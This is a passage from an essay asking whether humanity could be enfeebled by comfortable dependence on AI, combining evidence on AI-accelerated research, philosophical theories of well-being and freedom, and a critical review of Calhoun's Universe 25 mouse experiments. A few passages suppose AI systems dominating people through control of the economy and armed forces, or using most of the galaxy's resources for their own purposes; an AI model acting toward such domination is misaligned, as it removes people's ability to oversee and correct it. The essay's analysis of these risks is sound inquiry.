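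Such evidence could go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026. On November 29, 2026, less than two months after Google's report, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in its growing capabilities. This doesn't contradict the 88%, because AI can speed up researchers who still supervise it. At Anthropic, the effect may already be large. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two,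 and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

A single figure cannot show how fast the need for people is shrinking. Suppose the share of code changes that need very little human involvement starts at 12%. If it doubled every year, it would reach 96% in three years:

12% → 24% → 48% → 96%.

If it rose by ten percentage points a year instead, it would take more than eight years to get that far, and it might stall earlier because the last tasks are the hardest. Both growth rates are invented, but they show that the same 88% could mean very different things for someone planning a career. The trend is also becoming difficult to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

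Sceptics have to show more than a delay, because the claim they are answering is about a permanent loss. If AI systems need people for another twenty years, schools and governments will have time to prepare, but people would face the same incentives to stop learning afterwards. To rule out enfeeblement on these grounds, a sceptic has to name some essential work that machines will never do well. Judging what people want is perhaps the best candidate. It would keep people involved in setting goals, but they would not necessarily understand how power stations or hospitals work.

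A person's involvement in a change also doesn't show that they are competent. One engineer may steer an AI system by redesigning its whole approach, while another just asks it to try again, and both changes would count as needing a person. Most engineers who can do the redesigning learned by writing code themselves for years. Google could test whether their successors are learning to do it too by giving new recruits a flawed AI-written program every year and recording how many of the faults they find without AI's help.

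## Would comfortable permanent dependence be a catastrophe?

Suppose the sceptics are wrong, and Kelmar, the invented island country, comes to depend completely on its machines. The machines are reliable and treat the islanders well. They cure nearly every illness and keep everyone fed and housed. The islanders make music, fall in love, raise children and play football. But none of them can restart the power grid, set a broken leg or explain how water reaches the tap, and none of their descendants will ever be able to.

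People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether anything terrible has happened, either because they judge the islanders' lives differently or because they differ about what humanity as a whole has lost. It also matters that the islanders have lost only the ability to run their civilization. Some of them may be superb violinists, so they need not resemble the passengers in *WALL-E*.

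### Good lives without competence

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. By that standard, Kelmar is probably better off than any society in history. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, but in Kelmar almost none do. A hedonist would mind the lost competence only if it eventually made somebody bored, frightened or ill.

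On another theory, a life goes well when people get what they want. Most islanders do, but some wants are harder for a machine to satisfy. If a woman wants to build a boat herself, the machines can easily leave her to it. If she also wants her neighbours to need the boat, the machines cannot help her, because the neighbours already have better ones. If the neighbours pretended to need hers, she would believe that she had what she wanted, but she would be mistaken.

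Ordinary life already includes long periods of dependence. A six-year-old cannot earn a living, yet many people remember childhood as a very happy time. A retired bus driver may spend twenty years gardening and seeing her grandchildren while other people produce everything she uses, and nobody thinks her retirement is a catastrophe.

These examples show that dependence is compatible with a good life, but they are weaker evidence about lifelong dependence. Parents are glad to look after a six-year-old partly because she is growing up, and most would be distressed if she stayed six forever, however cheerful she was. The bus driver still has the judgment she gained over a lifetime. She and the child also live among competent adults who can step in if somebody treats them badly.

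### The Culture and a solved world

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined the most attractive version of this future in his science-fiction novels about the Culture, a civilization of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Banks (1994) explained in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that its factories run themselves and any work people do is more like a hobby. People live for 350 to 400 years and can switch off pain at will. Very intelligent machines called Minds run the starships, on which humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

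The people of the Culture still have some influence. Anyone can call a referendum on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote, although a machine usually carries out the result. Passengers on a starship have less say, but even the most arrogant ship pretends to listen if they ask for a detour to watch a supernova. People can also leave the Culture, but they then lose access to its technology.

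Banks did not think comfort would be enough. He believed people hate feeling either exploited or useless, and that the Culture's humans would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. They take comfort in the good works of Contact, the small section of their society that deals with other civilizations. He also thought they needed regular reminders that their easy life took effort to achieve and maintain, or they would become decadent.

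Critics have noticed how much of this depends on the Minds. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes them as governing the worlds where people live. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes another scholar's observation that the main plot of the novel *Excession* happens over the humans' heads. The referendums matter only as long as the Minds respect the results, and Banks could decide that they would because he was writing fiction.

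In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines that AI development has gone well and that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and he asks what would then make life worth living. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. In "shallow redundancy", machines have taken over paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture, in which education prepares them for art, sport, conversation and the enjoyment of nature. In "deep redundancy", even self-improvement no longer requires effort. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit their brains so that they knew a subject without studying it.

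Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that people in utopia would have more opportunities to do so. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but points out that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning, which readers would need to know to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

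Only part of this defence applies to Kelmar. Bostrom is mainly defending lives in which nobody needs people's effort, but the people living them might still be extremely capable. Someone who could acquire a degree in electrical engineering overnight would hardly be enfeebled, even if nobody needed their work.

### What a pleasant life might leave out

The best-known argument against hedonism is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user might believe she was writing a great novel while she was really floating in a tank. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person as well as have pleasant experiences.

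The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, just under half chose to stay. Some of people's reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for the life they already have. The friendships and football matches in Kelmar are also real, unlike those in the machine.

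Nozick's "result machine" is much closer to advanced AI than his more famous experience machine. It produces any result in the world that its user would have produced. If she wanted to cure a disease, the patients would really recover. Nozick still found it troubling that such machines would live people's lives for them.

This objection is much stronger for some activities than for others. A surgeon who insisted on doing an operation herself when a machine would save more patients would be putting her own achievement ahead of their lives. But a father who had a machine write his daughter's wedding speech would miss much of the point of giving one. People in Kelmar could let machines do the surgery and still write their own speeches.

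Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Perfectionists believe that a good life develops and uses important human capacities, such as reason. On both theories the islanders have lost something, but not everything. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and suggested that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. An islander who trains for six years to climb a cliff has achieved something difficult, even though a helicopter could have taken her to the top in a minute.

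A perfectionist could answer that governing a country uses abilities that climbing does not, but few people govern anything today. A warehouse worker who follows a scanner's instructions for ten hours a day may use fewer of her abilities than the climber. On these theories, life in Kelmar can therefore be better than many existing lives and still much worse than the best life people could have.

### At the mercy of kind machines

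Another objection applies even if the islanders lack nothing on the list. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not they use it. A slave whose master is always kind is still unfree, because she depends on his continuing goodwill.

Bales applies this idea to AI. If capable AI systems controlled the economy and the armed forces, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense without ever giving an order. He notes that another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, thinks people should want to avoid being subject to such power even if it is never used. But domination is not certain, because AI systems might set up institutions that limited their own power over people.

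Kelmar's machines could reduce the problem by creating independent courts or letting people switch to a rival system. But the islanders might not know enough to use these protections well. For instance, they could appeal a decision about their water supply but be unable to tell whether the judge's explanation made sense.

It also matters whether the machines have anything like a will. Farmers depend on the weather, but it does not dominate them, because it has no intentions. If the machines are only tools, the islanders may be at the mercy of whoever can instruct the machines, or of nobody at all. If good treatment is guaranteed, as this case assumes, a hedonist will see no harm in the arrangement. Pettit's argument will persuade only people who care about their standing as well as their treatment. For example, an adult whose rich brother pays for everything may feel humiliated even if she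 knows he will never stop.

### Recipients, agents and the capacity to care

A related worry is that people will stop taking responsibility for their lives. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can be harmed or helped but do not set and pursue moral goals of their own. Human adults are both. Danaher thinks agency weakens without exercise, like a muscle, though he does not expect people to lose their status as agents.

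Danaher expects AI to reduce the need for agency at work, in government and in private life. For example, an official might refuse someone's welfare claim because an algorithm suspects fraud. If she does not understand the reason and cannot question it, she does little more than pass on the algorithm's judgment. A basic income would give unemployed people money, but Danaher thinks it would in some ways make them more like passive recipients. They might hope to be more active in their personal lives, but AI assistants would increasingly choose their partners and exercise plans, and even motivate them to follow the plans.

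Danaher argues that comfortable permanent dependence would undermine values that modern civilization is built on. Ancient Greek ethics treats courage and honesty as traits that people develop through their own actions, and liberal states give people rights partly because they can run their own lives. The political point seems stronger. If machines make every important decision in Kelmar, the islanders' right to take part in politics may come to look like a formality, and perhaps nobody will bother to defend it.

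Danaher's argument about private life is less convincing. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects that Danaher shows people will be tempted to rely too heavily on AI assistants, but not that most will give in. Many readers of Nozick say they would refuse the experience machine, and Chan thinks they might refuse overbearing assistants for similar reasons. Chan admits that people often fail to carry out such intentions. Still, some moral choices are hard to hand over completely, since someone who has a machine draft an apology must still be the one who is sorry.

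Rousse, who believes the real danger is that people will lose the capacity to care, worries about AI drafting too. He argues that people often discover what matters to them by struggling to put it into words. The phrase "sexual harassment", for instance, helped women recognize mistreatment at work as a shared problem and organize against it. If an AI assistant had turned each woman's unease into a tactful request for a transfer, many might have got the transfer without learning that others had the same problem.

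Rousse therefore distinguishes AI that caters to people from AI that cares for them. A system that caters gives people what they want in the moment. A good caregiver also considers what they "want to want", an idea Rousse takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man may want to watch another episode but wish he were the kind of brother who visited his sister. A catering system plays the episode, while a caring one might remind him that he had planned to call her, without making the call for him.

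By this standard, Kelmar could be helpless and still be a good place to live, because its people might care passionately about their choirs, their friends and the seabirds on the cliffs. Caring doesn't guarantee a good society, though. Rousse himself notes that drug cartels care about their business. His argument is therefore a reason to fear machines that leave people with nothing to care about, but not every kind of dependence.

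Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay by a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, describes a milder loss. The writer expects people to get worse at making judgments as algorithms decide more for them, to have fewer lucky encounters as recommendations replace chance, and to get less practice in critical thinking if AI ends writing assignments. Humanity would survive with a poorer way of life, a danger the writer calls existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense".

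The essay dismisses catastrophic scenarios partly because the AI of 2023 could not make complicated plans. AI has since become much better at planning, so that reason is out of date. The argument about impoverishment does not depend on how well AI can plan. But impoverishment is a matter of degree, and people who rarely come across an unexpected book are only a little worse off, which is far from a catastrophe.

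### The argument from lost potential

Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future, can accept that everyone in Kelmar is happy and still worry about the happy lives that would never exist. Suppose all humanity lives as the islanders do, with ten billion people on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. If people could otherwise have settled a million similar planets for the same length of time, only one in a million of the possible happy lives would ever exist.

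The size of this loss depends on whether it is good to create additional happy people. Someone who thinks morality is about helping people who exist, or will exist anyway, may conclude that nobody has lost anything. Greaves notes that on such views it is less clear how bad even extinction would be. A longtermist could still point to knowledge that nobody will discover or injustices that nobody will correct, but these losses are harder to count.

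The argument also depends on permanence. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the galaxies that people could reach out of range each year. Ten thousand years of comfortable dependence would therefore cost:

10,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 1/500,000

of what humanity could have reached. If people then recovered, they would have lost very little of their long-term potential, provided that nothing worse had happened in the meantime.

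People might stay at home while AI settles the galaxy on their behalf. If the AI created vast numbers of flourishing conscious beings, much of the value that longtermists hope for would still exist. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, even the replacement of humanity by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. AI without feelings could also achieve a good outcome by creating other beings that had them. But if it filled the galaxy with unconscious factories, nobody would be there to benefit.

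Some people will feel that even the good version of dependence does not fulfil *humanity's* potential, much as a parent who writes a child's essay does not fulfil the child's potential. This objection is reasonable if humanity's potential includes governing itself and making its own discoveries, but much weaker if what matters is the number of good lives. A longtermist who holds the second view should worry more about the values of the AI systems than about whether people on Earth can repair the technology they depend on.

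Many futures would also fall between these extremes. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against dividing futures into near-best and catastrophic ones, partly because different groups may end up controlling different shares of resources. For example, dependent humans might direct a tenth of the galaxy's resources towards good ends, while independent AI systems use the rest for their own purposes. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much must be lost for a future to count as one.

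### Four kinds of dependence

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of an existential catastrophe don't depend on whether people agreed to lose their potential. Critch and Krueger's narrower definition covers comfortable dependence only if it ends in extinction.

To compare different kinds of dependence, suppose that the machines only look after people, and take some invented values: 100 for a future in which humanity resumes its development, 10 for permanent comfort on Earth, and 0 for extinction.

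Suppose first that people choose dependence freely and keep a reliable way back. If there is a 90% chance that a later generation takes it, the expected value of the future is:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91.

This is not an existential catastrophe, because people have kept nearly all of their potential. If they instead choose dependence and make it irreversible, the expected value falls to 10. That would be a catastrophe by both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions if the lost development would have been as valuable as the example assumes.

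The irreversible choice resembles what Ord calls a desired dystopia. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, this is a civilization that lacks most of the value it could have had, but where most people want to live as they do. Yet Ord's phrase "little or no value" sounds wrong for a place full of happy people. Pablo (2023) observed in an edit to the entry that whether a society counts as a dystopia may depend on which moral theory one accepts.

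People might also drift into dependence that is stable but not quite irreversible. Greaves considers a dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of ending, and argues that it should still count as an existential catastrophe. With the same chance of recovery, stable dependence would be worth:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

People could still reach the best possible future, but they almost certainly never will. If the expected value was 91 beforehand, they have lost about 88% of it. Greaves suggests that a catastrophe might require a loss of 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable, so this case would count as a catastrophe only under the lower threshold.

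It may also be hard to say when the catastrophe happened. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship becomes permanent without the people living under it knowing. When they find out, the catastrophe has already occurred. Similarly, the islanders of Kelmar might try to take over their power grid and discover that they cannot learn how, when the decisive loss might have come eighty years earlier with the death of the last good teacher.

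Finally, people might drift into dependence on machines that will eventually fail. If the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding or dying out, the expected value is 50, which is much higher than for stable dependence. Humanity's long-term prospects could therefore be better if the machines fail than if they never do, although billions might die in the breakdown. A hedonist who cares mainly about the people alive at the time would strongly prefer the reliable machines.

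The table compares these four cases according to each view. "Drifted" means that nobody ever made a deliberate choice.

| View | Chosen, reversible | Chosen, irreversible | Drifted, stable | Drifted, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, for people living in that society | Good | Good | Good | Disastrous if the machines fail |
| Satisfied preferences | Good | Good unless later people want to leave | Good if people's wants are their own | Bad, since people want to be safe |
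| Objective lists and perfectionism | A loss that people can make good | A lasting loss, but perhaps still a good life | The same lasting loss | A loss, followed by danger |
| Freedom from domination | Acceptable if people can really leave | Unfree, especially later generations | Unfree, even under kind machines | Unfree and unsafe |
| Rousse's view | Acceptable if people still care | Bad if caring fades | Bad if caring fades | Bad if people no longer care enough to help one another |
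| Lost potential (Bostrom and Ord) | Not a catastrophe | A catastrophe, unless AI realizes the potential | Probably a catastrophe, with the same exception | A catastrophe if survivors never rebuild |

### Can contented people be wrong about their lives?

If a visitor asked the islanders whether they were well off, nearly all of them would say yes. For a hedonist, their answers are good evidence that they are well off, provided the islanders are honest, because they know how they feel. The answers are weaker evidence on the other views, since people can be happy without knowing what they have missed.

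The philosopher Jon Elster compared people who stop wanting what they cannot have to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People who have never had a choice may stop wanting one. Bales notes that shaping people's beliefs and preferences is itself a way to exercise power over them. If Kelmar's machines taught every child that engineering was dull, the visitor could conclude very little from the adults' lack of interest in it.

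Suppose the visitor starts out unsure, and gives an even chance that life in Kelmar is good by the standards she cares about. She thinks that 95% of people would say they were content if it was good, but that 90% would say so even if it was bad. After one islander says he is content, her estimate should rise only to:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

If only 20% would say so when life was bad, her estimate should rise to about 83%. So the answer is useful only to the extent that people would have answered differently in worse conditions. Asking thousands more islanders would not help much if the same upbringing had shaped all their answers.

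But outsiders misjudge other people's lives too. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that just over half of the 153 people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected otherwise. A visitor proud of her competence might similarly underestimate life in a society where nobody needed to be competent. Every society shapes what its children want, including societies that teach them to admire hard work.

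People's choices can be more informative than their stated opinions. Banks suggested that if most people in the Culture spent their time on drugs, they would know that something was wrong with ordinary life. Kelmar could let a random selection of twenty-year-olds spend two years running a small town without machines, then offer them a choice between the two ways of life. If most gladly went home, that would be much better evidence than a survey of people who had never left. The evidence would still be limited, because two years is too short to become a good surgeon, and the volunteers would know that the machines could rescue them.

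### Choosing for later generations

Even if every living person voted for permanent dependence, most of the people it affected would have no say. At the present rate of births, people born after the vote would outnumber the eight billion voters in about 62 years, and the arrangement might last for millions of years.

Every generation makes some choices for its successors. Parents decide which language their children will speak, and governments build cities that people will live in for centuries. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Even without such a rule, people can usually amend a law they dislike, but they could not reverse their ancestors' decision to depend on AI if nobody had the skills to live without it.

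The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. This seems a good reason not to choose irreversible dependence for people who have not been born. But a different choice would have led different couples to meet and have different children, so these people might never have existed. If their lives are happy, it is hard to say that the choice made *them* worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It weakens the complaint that the choice harmed particular people, though the choice could still be wrong because it left the world with worse options.

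People who refused AI would also be making a choice for later generations. If Kelmar banned medical AI to preserve its surgeons' skills, some children would die of illnesses that machines could have cured, and they would not have agreed to that either. A fairer arrangement would let people use the machines while preserving a real way to stop. The islanders would have to accept that some people in every generation would spend years learning work that machines already did better.

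## Do the mouse utopia experiments show that comfort causes decline?

The thought experiment assumes that Kelmar's people stay healthy and contented. Many people doubt that a real population would, and they often cite a colony of mice that had plenty of everything and died out. John B. Calhoun, an ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, started the colony in Maryland in 1968 and called it Universe 25. If comfort killed the mice, an easy life might be dangerous for people too, even if their machines never failed.

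### What happened in Universe 25

Calhoun's 1973 paper "Death Squared" describes a square metal pen, about 2.6 metres on each side, with walls that the mice could not climb over. It had 256 nest boxes with room for 15 mice each, so 3,840 could nest at once. The food hoppers could supply about 9,500 mice and the water bottles more than 6,000. Calhoun kept the pen warm and free of predators, and provided nesting material.

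He began with four male and four female BALB/c mice, an inbred white laboratory strain. They produced their first litters after 104 days. The population then doubled about every 55 days and reached 620 on day 315. After that it doubled only every 145 days, and it peaked on day 560 at about 2,200, or 57% of what the nest boxes could hold. No mouse born after day 600 lived to adulthood. The older mice survived for a long time, but the last had died by spring 1973, according to the science-history magazine Distillations.

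Calhoun thought the trouble began around day 315. By then 150 adults had formed 14 social groups and occupied the best nesting areas, and about 470 young mice were growing up. In the wild, young mice that find no place in a group move away. These mice could not leave, and few places became free because the adults lived long. Males that failed to win a place gathered on the open floor, where they hardly moved except to attack one another. Territorial males gradually stopped defending their areas. Nursing females then had to defend their own nests and became so aggressive that they wounded their young or drove them out before weaning.

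Many of the females that grew up in these conditions never conceived. Calhoun called their male counterparts "the beautiful ones" because they had sleek coats and no scars. They ate, drank, slept and groomed themselves, but they never fought or courted. Researchers moved some of the late-born mice to uncrowded enclosures, where they still produced hardly any young.

### How a study of crowding became a warning about ease

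At first most people took Calhoun's work as a warning about crowded cities. In a 1962 *Scientific American* article, he had described rats that became so used to eating in company that they packed into one pen and left others nearly empty. He called this a "behavioral sink". *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2009) reports that infant mortality was about 80% in severely crowded enclosures without a sink and 96% in those with one. The journalist Tom Wolfe applied the term to New York, and novels, films and comics about overpopulation followed.

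Calhoun also encouraged people to draw a lesson about comfort. He called his enclosures utopias and described one as having "an always replete cafeteria". Ramsden and Adams point out that this seemed to cast doubt on the welfare state, since the animals' problems grew worse even though they had all the food they could eat. Calhoun also told an interviewer that if we try to make everyone totally happy, "we'll destroy mankind". But he was not a pessimist. He believed population growth had pushed people to invent new tools and social roles, and feared they would stagnate without such pressure.

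The music critic Ted Gioia applies the experiment to AI in *Is Silicon Valley Building Universe 25?*, a June 2024 essay in The Honest Broker. He predicts that people would lose their vocations and sense of purpose if AI took care of all their needs. He argues that if mice need challenges to flourish, people must need them even more. Briefly's *AI and the Abundance Bubble* similarly compares the experiment to a world in which information and intelligence are plentiful and free. Both arguments resemble the Time Traveller's first theory about the Eloi, that security makes a species feeble.

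Most of the mice were not comfortable, which is a serious problem for Gioia's argument. They had unlimited food, but many had no safe place to sleep. In an essay on a 1972 film of the survivors, Adams and Ramsden (2017) describe the earlier generations as having ragged ears, tails chewed to stumps and enlarged adrenal glands, a sign of prolonged stress. These animals faced more challenges than they could cope with. Only the beautiful ones led quiet lives, and they appeared after the society around them had broken down.

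### What would isolate comfort

Calhoun's Universe 25 combined at least six conditions: abundant food, no predators, severe crowding, no way out, only eight founding mice, and rarely changed bedding. He had no second enclosure that differed in just one of them, so the result cannot show which condition mattered.

To test comfort, he would have needed four kinds of enclosure, with several copies of each:

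- free food, uncrowded;
- free food, crowded;
- food that the mice had to work for, uncrowded;
- food that the mice had to work for, crowded.

All the mice would need to get the same amount of food so that hunger didn't affect the result. The researchers could prevent crowding by regularly removing some of the young. If comfort is harmful, the colonies with free food should do worse than the ones that work for it, whether or not they are crowded. If crowding is to blame, the crowded colonies should decline even if the mice work for their food.

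Calhoun did use a control group later. ADAMHA News' *Rats Given 'Culture' As Defense Against Overcrowding* (1978), from the newsletter of the federal agency that oversaw his institute, describes two identical enclosures that started with 16 rats each. In one, a computer released water only when a male and a female were at the fountain together, and released food only when all the rats in the dining area belonged to the same "social class", meaning they were similarly active. Calhoun hoped these rules would help the rats withstand a fourfold increase in density. Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret, because the rules both made the rats work harder for food and water and limited their contact with strangers. According to Ramsden and Adams, the institute decided in 1983 to end Calhoun's contract, a year before he was due to complete his research.

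Ordinary laboratory mice provide a better test. The BALB/c strain, which breeders still sell, descends from mice that the geneticist Halsey Bagg acquired in 1913. For more than a century, these mice have had free food, warm cages and no predators. Breeders choose which animals to mate and move the young to new cages, so the mice are never as crowded as those in Universe 25. Comfort alone has not stopped the strain from reproducing.

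### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody has repeated Universe 25 exactly. In *Mouse Utopia*, an essay on the evidence for Calhoun's claims, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen found only two partial replications by other people. One, Kessler's 1966 thesis, came before Universe 25, so it can only test Calhoun's general ideas.

Kessler started with 16 pairs of mice from four strains and let them breed until each mouse had less than three square inches of space. Universe 25 had about 4.6 square inches of floor per mouse at its peak, not counting the walls and nest boxes. Kessler's mice mated abnormally, withdrew socially and lost many of their young, but the populations stayed stable and the adults were generally healthy. Mice that Kessler moved to less crowded enclosures bred again.

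The second thesis, by Hammock in 1971, used Swiss Webster mice, a different strain. A pilot study produced much abnormal behavior, but none of the mice resembled the beautiful ones. In the main experiment, the population stopped growing at a low density, mostly because adults killed the young, and it recovered whenever Hammock removed some animals.

Calhoun himself had seen something similar in wild rats. In 1947 he put five pregnant females in a quarter-acre pen in Towson, Maryland, with plenty of food. He calculated that the pen could hold 5,000 rats, but over two years the population levelled off at about 150 and never exceeded 200.

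| Colony | Founders | Crowding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towson pen | Five pregnant wild rats | Low | Stable |
| Kessler | 16 pairs from four strains | Extreme | Stable |
| Universe 25 | Four pairs from one inbred strain | Severe | Died out |
| Hammock's main experiment | Swiss Webster mice | Low | Stable |
| BALB/c breeding colonies | Bagg's stock | Low, because breeders separate the mice | Still breeding |

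All five colonies had abundant food and no predators, but only one died out. This is strong evidence that comfort alone is not enough to cause collapse, though Universe 25 also grew for 18 months before it declined, and Hammock's experiment was short.

Branwen also complains that Calhoun published very little of his data. The name Universe 25 implies at least 24 earlier attempts, and it is unclear how many of them collapsed. If only one colony in 25 had died out, people would probably regard it as an oddity.

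Gwizdałła and Duś (2026) faced the same lack of data when they built a computer simulation of the colony in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*. They had to guess many details, such as how readily the females mated. With identical settings, some of their simulated populations grew quickly while others died out. Only a few dozen of several thousand runs came within 20 mice of Calhoun's totals for both adults and the whole population on day 315. These results suggest that a second colony could easily have developed quite differently. They don't show that Universe 25 was unusual, because any particular pair of totals is unlikely in a random process.

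### Crowding, mutations or dirty bedding?

Calhoun himself attributed the decline to unwanted contact. He believed that rats and people can cope with groups of about twelve, but that in larger groups they have too many encounters they cannot control, so they become hostile or withdraw. Adams and Ramsden stress that he blamed how the space was divided more than the number of animals in it. Flashbak's article *Death Squared* reports that in other experiments, extra rooms let rodents live at high density with far less harm.

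There are signs that space mattered in Universe 25 too. Gwizdałła and Duś note that between days 86 and 338 one section of the pen produced 13 young while another produced 111. Some later writers think that a few aggressive males guarded the best areas, which crowded the other mice together. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025) proposes a related theory, that the social hierarchy breaks down because the animals are isolated from the outside world but fully visible to one another. Its simulation takes a schedule of rising and falling uncertainty as an input, so matching Calhoun's curve does not show that uncertainty caused the collapse.

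Ramsden and Adams retold the history in their 2024 book *Rat City*. The biologist Lee Alan Dugatkin writes in *Dr. Calhoun's Mousery*, published the same year, that nobody has found evidence of a behavioral sink in any wild population. That makes sense if the sink depended on the animals being unable to leave, because wild animals usually can.

In 2017 Michael Woodley of Menie and his co-authors argued that genetics explained the collapse. Easy conditions, they proposed, allowed mice with harmful mutations to survive, and these mice disrupted the social life of the others. This would connect comfort to collapse more directly than Calhoun's theory does, and they extended it to modern human societies.

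The main difficulty is time. Adams and Ramsden describe the last survivors as third- or fourth-generation descendants of the founders. A mouse is born with roughly 30 new mutations, and about 1.5% of its genome codes for proteins. Over four generations, a line of descent would therefore collect about:

4 × 30 × 0.015 ≈ 2

new mutations in those regions. Some mutations elsewhere also do harm, but it is hard to see how so few could ruin an entire colony when BALB/c mice have bred in cages for hundreds of generations. The founders could still have carried older genetic defects, and an inbred strain may be unusually fragile. Kessler's mixed strains did much better, although Kessler also used more founders and a different enclosure.

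Branwen thinks genetics deserves more attention because the late-born mice failed to breed even after leaving the colony. But bad early experiences could have had the same effect. One way to test this would have been to have healthy mothers from another colony raise some of the last pups. If the pups had grown up normally, the cause would probably have been social. If not, it would probably have been genetic or an infection before birth.

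Disease could also explain the decline. When Calhoun presented the work to the Royal Society of Medicine, he said his team removed most of the droppings and dirty bedding every six weeks to two months and never sterilized anything. He pointed out that the adults lived longer than most laboratory mice. The last 27 mice were all at least 987 days old, which makes a severe general illness unlikely. But an infection can make animals infertile without killing them, and nobody checked for one.

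Crowding in a closed pen is still the most likely cause of the early fighting and neglect, which began just after the colony ran out of good nesting areas. It explains the final extinction less well, because Kessler's mice were even more crowded and kept breeding.

### People in crowded rooms

In the late 1960s the psychologist Jonathan Freedman began the first laboratory studies of human crowding at Stanford University. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, had encouraged him. Groups worked on mental tasks for several hours in rooms of different sizes. They did just as well in the smallest room, where each person had about four square feet, as in the larger ones. In another experiment, men became more competitive in a small room and women less competitive.

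Freedman's volunteers knew they would go home the same day, so he could not recreate the confinement that was the most important feature of Universe 25. Prisons come closer, and in the 1970s Paul Paulus and his colleagues found higher death rates and more psychiatric problems in American prison populations when they were more crowded. Ramsden and Adams report that some researchers who surveyed cities linked density to social problems, some found no link, and others found fewer problems in denser places. In his 1975 book *Crowding and Behavior*, Freedman warned that blaming density could distract people from causes such as poverty.

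None of this research tests comfort, which is Gioia's concern. He points instead to people having fewer friends, less sex and fewer children than earlier generations. These trends may be worrying, but they only superficially resemble what happened to the mice, because people in rich countries can use contraception and many who have one child could have had three. Calhoun was more careful about this comparison than many of his admirers. He told ADAMHA News that crowding had been shown to increase human fertility, and that anyone reasoning from mice to people had "to ask the right questions".

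### What mice have to lose

The enfeeblement argument is about skills that people must teach one another, such as running a power grid, and mice have no comparable skills. Calhoun supplied the food in Universe 25 throughout the experiment. No mouse had ever known how to fill a food hopper, so the colony had no such skill to lose. The mice depended on him as much when their numbers were doubling every 55 days as when they stopped breeding.

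The beautiful ones are the nearest parallel to human enfeeblement. Calhoun said in the 1972 film that they "never learned to court" or to be aggressive enough to defend a nest. If he was right, one generation failed to acquire abilities that its parents had and could not acquire them later, even in better conditions, which is a reason to take interrupted learning seriously. But the mice failed to learn because adults had attacked and abandoned them, so the comparison has the same weakness as Russell's example of children raised by wolves.

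Zoos offer better evidence on whether animals lose abilities when someone else provides for them. In 2008 Kristen Jule and her colleagues reviewed 45 attempts to release carnivores into the wild. Animals born in captivity did worse than animals caught in the wild and were especially likely to starve or fail to avoid predators. Practice can help captive-born animals. Black-footed ferrets raised in outdoor pens with burrows and live prairie dogs, their natural prey, survived better after release than ferrets raised in cages.

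## Does dependence reinforce itself and become hard to reverse?

Reliance on AI could become harder to reverse as it grows, because people who lose a skill have more reason to hand over the next task. Several separate processes could drive this cycle, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

### What could keep people from going back

Disuse is the most familiar way that dependence reinforces itself. An accountant who lets an AI system prepare every tax return gets slower at preparing them herself, which gives her more reason to use the system for the next one. She can reverse this by practising, as long as she remembers enough to start.

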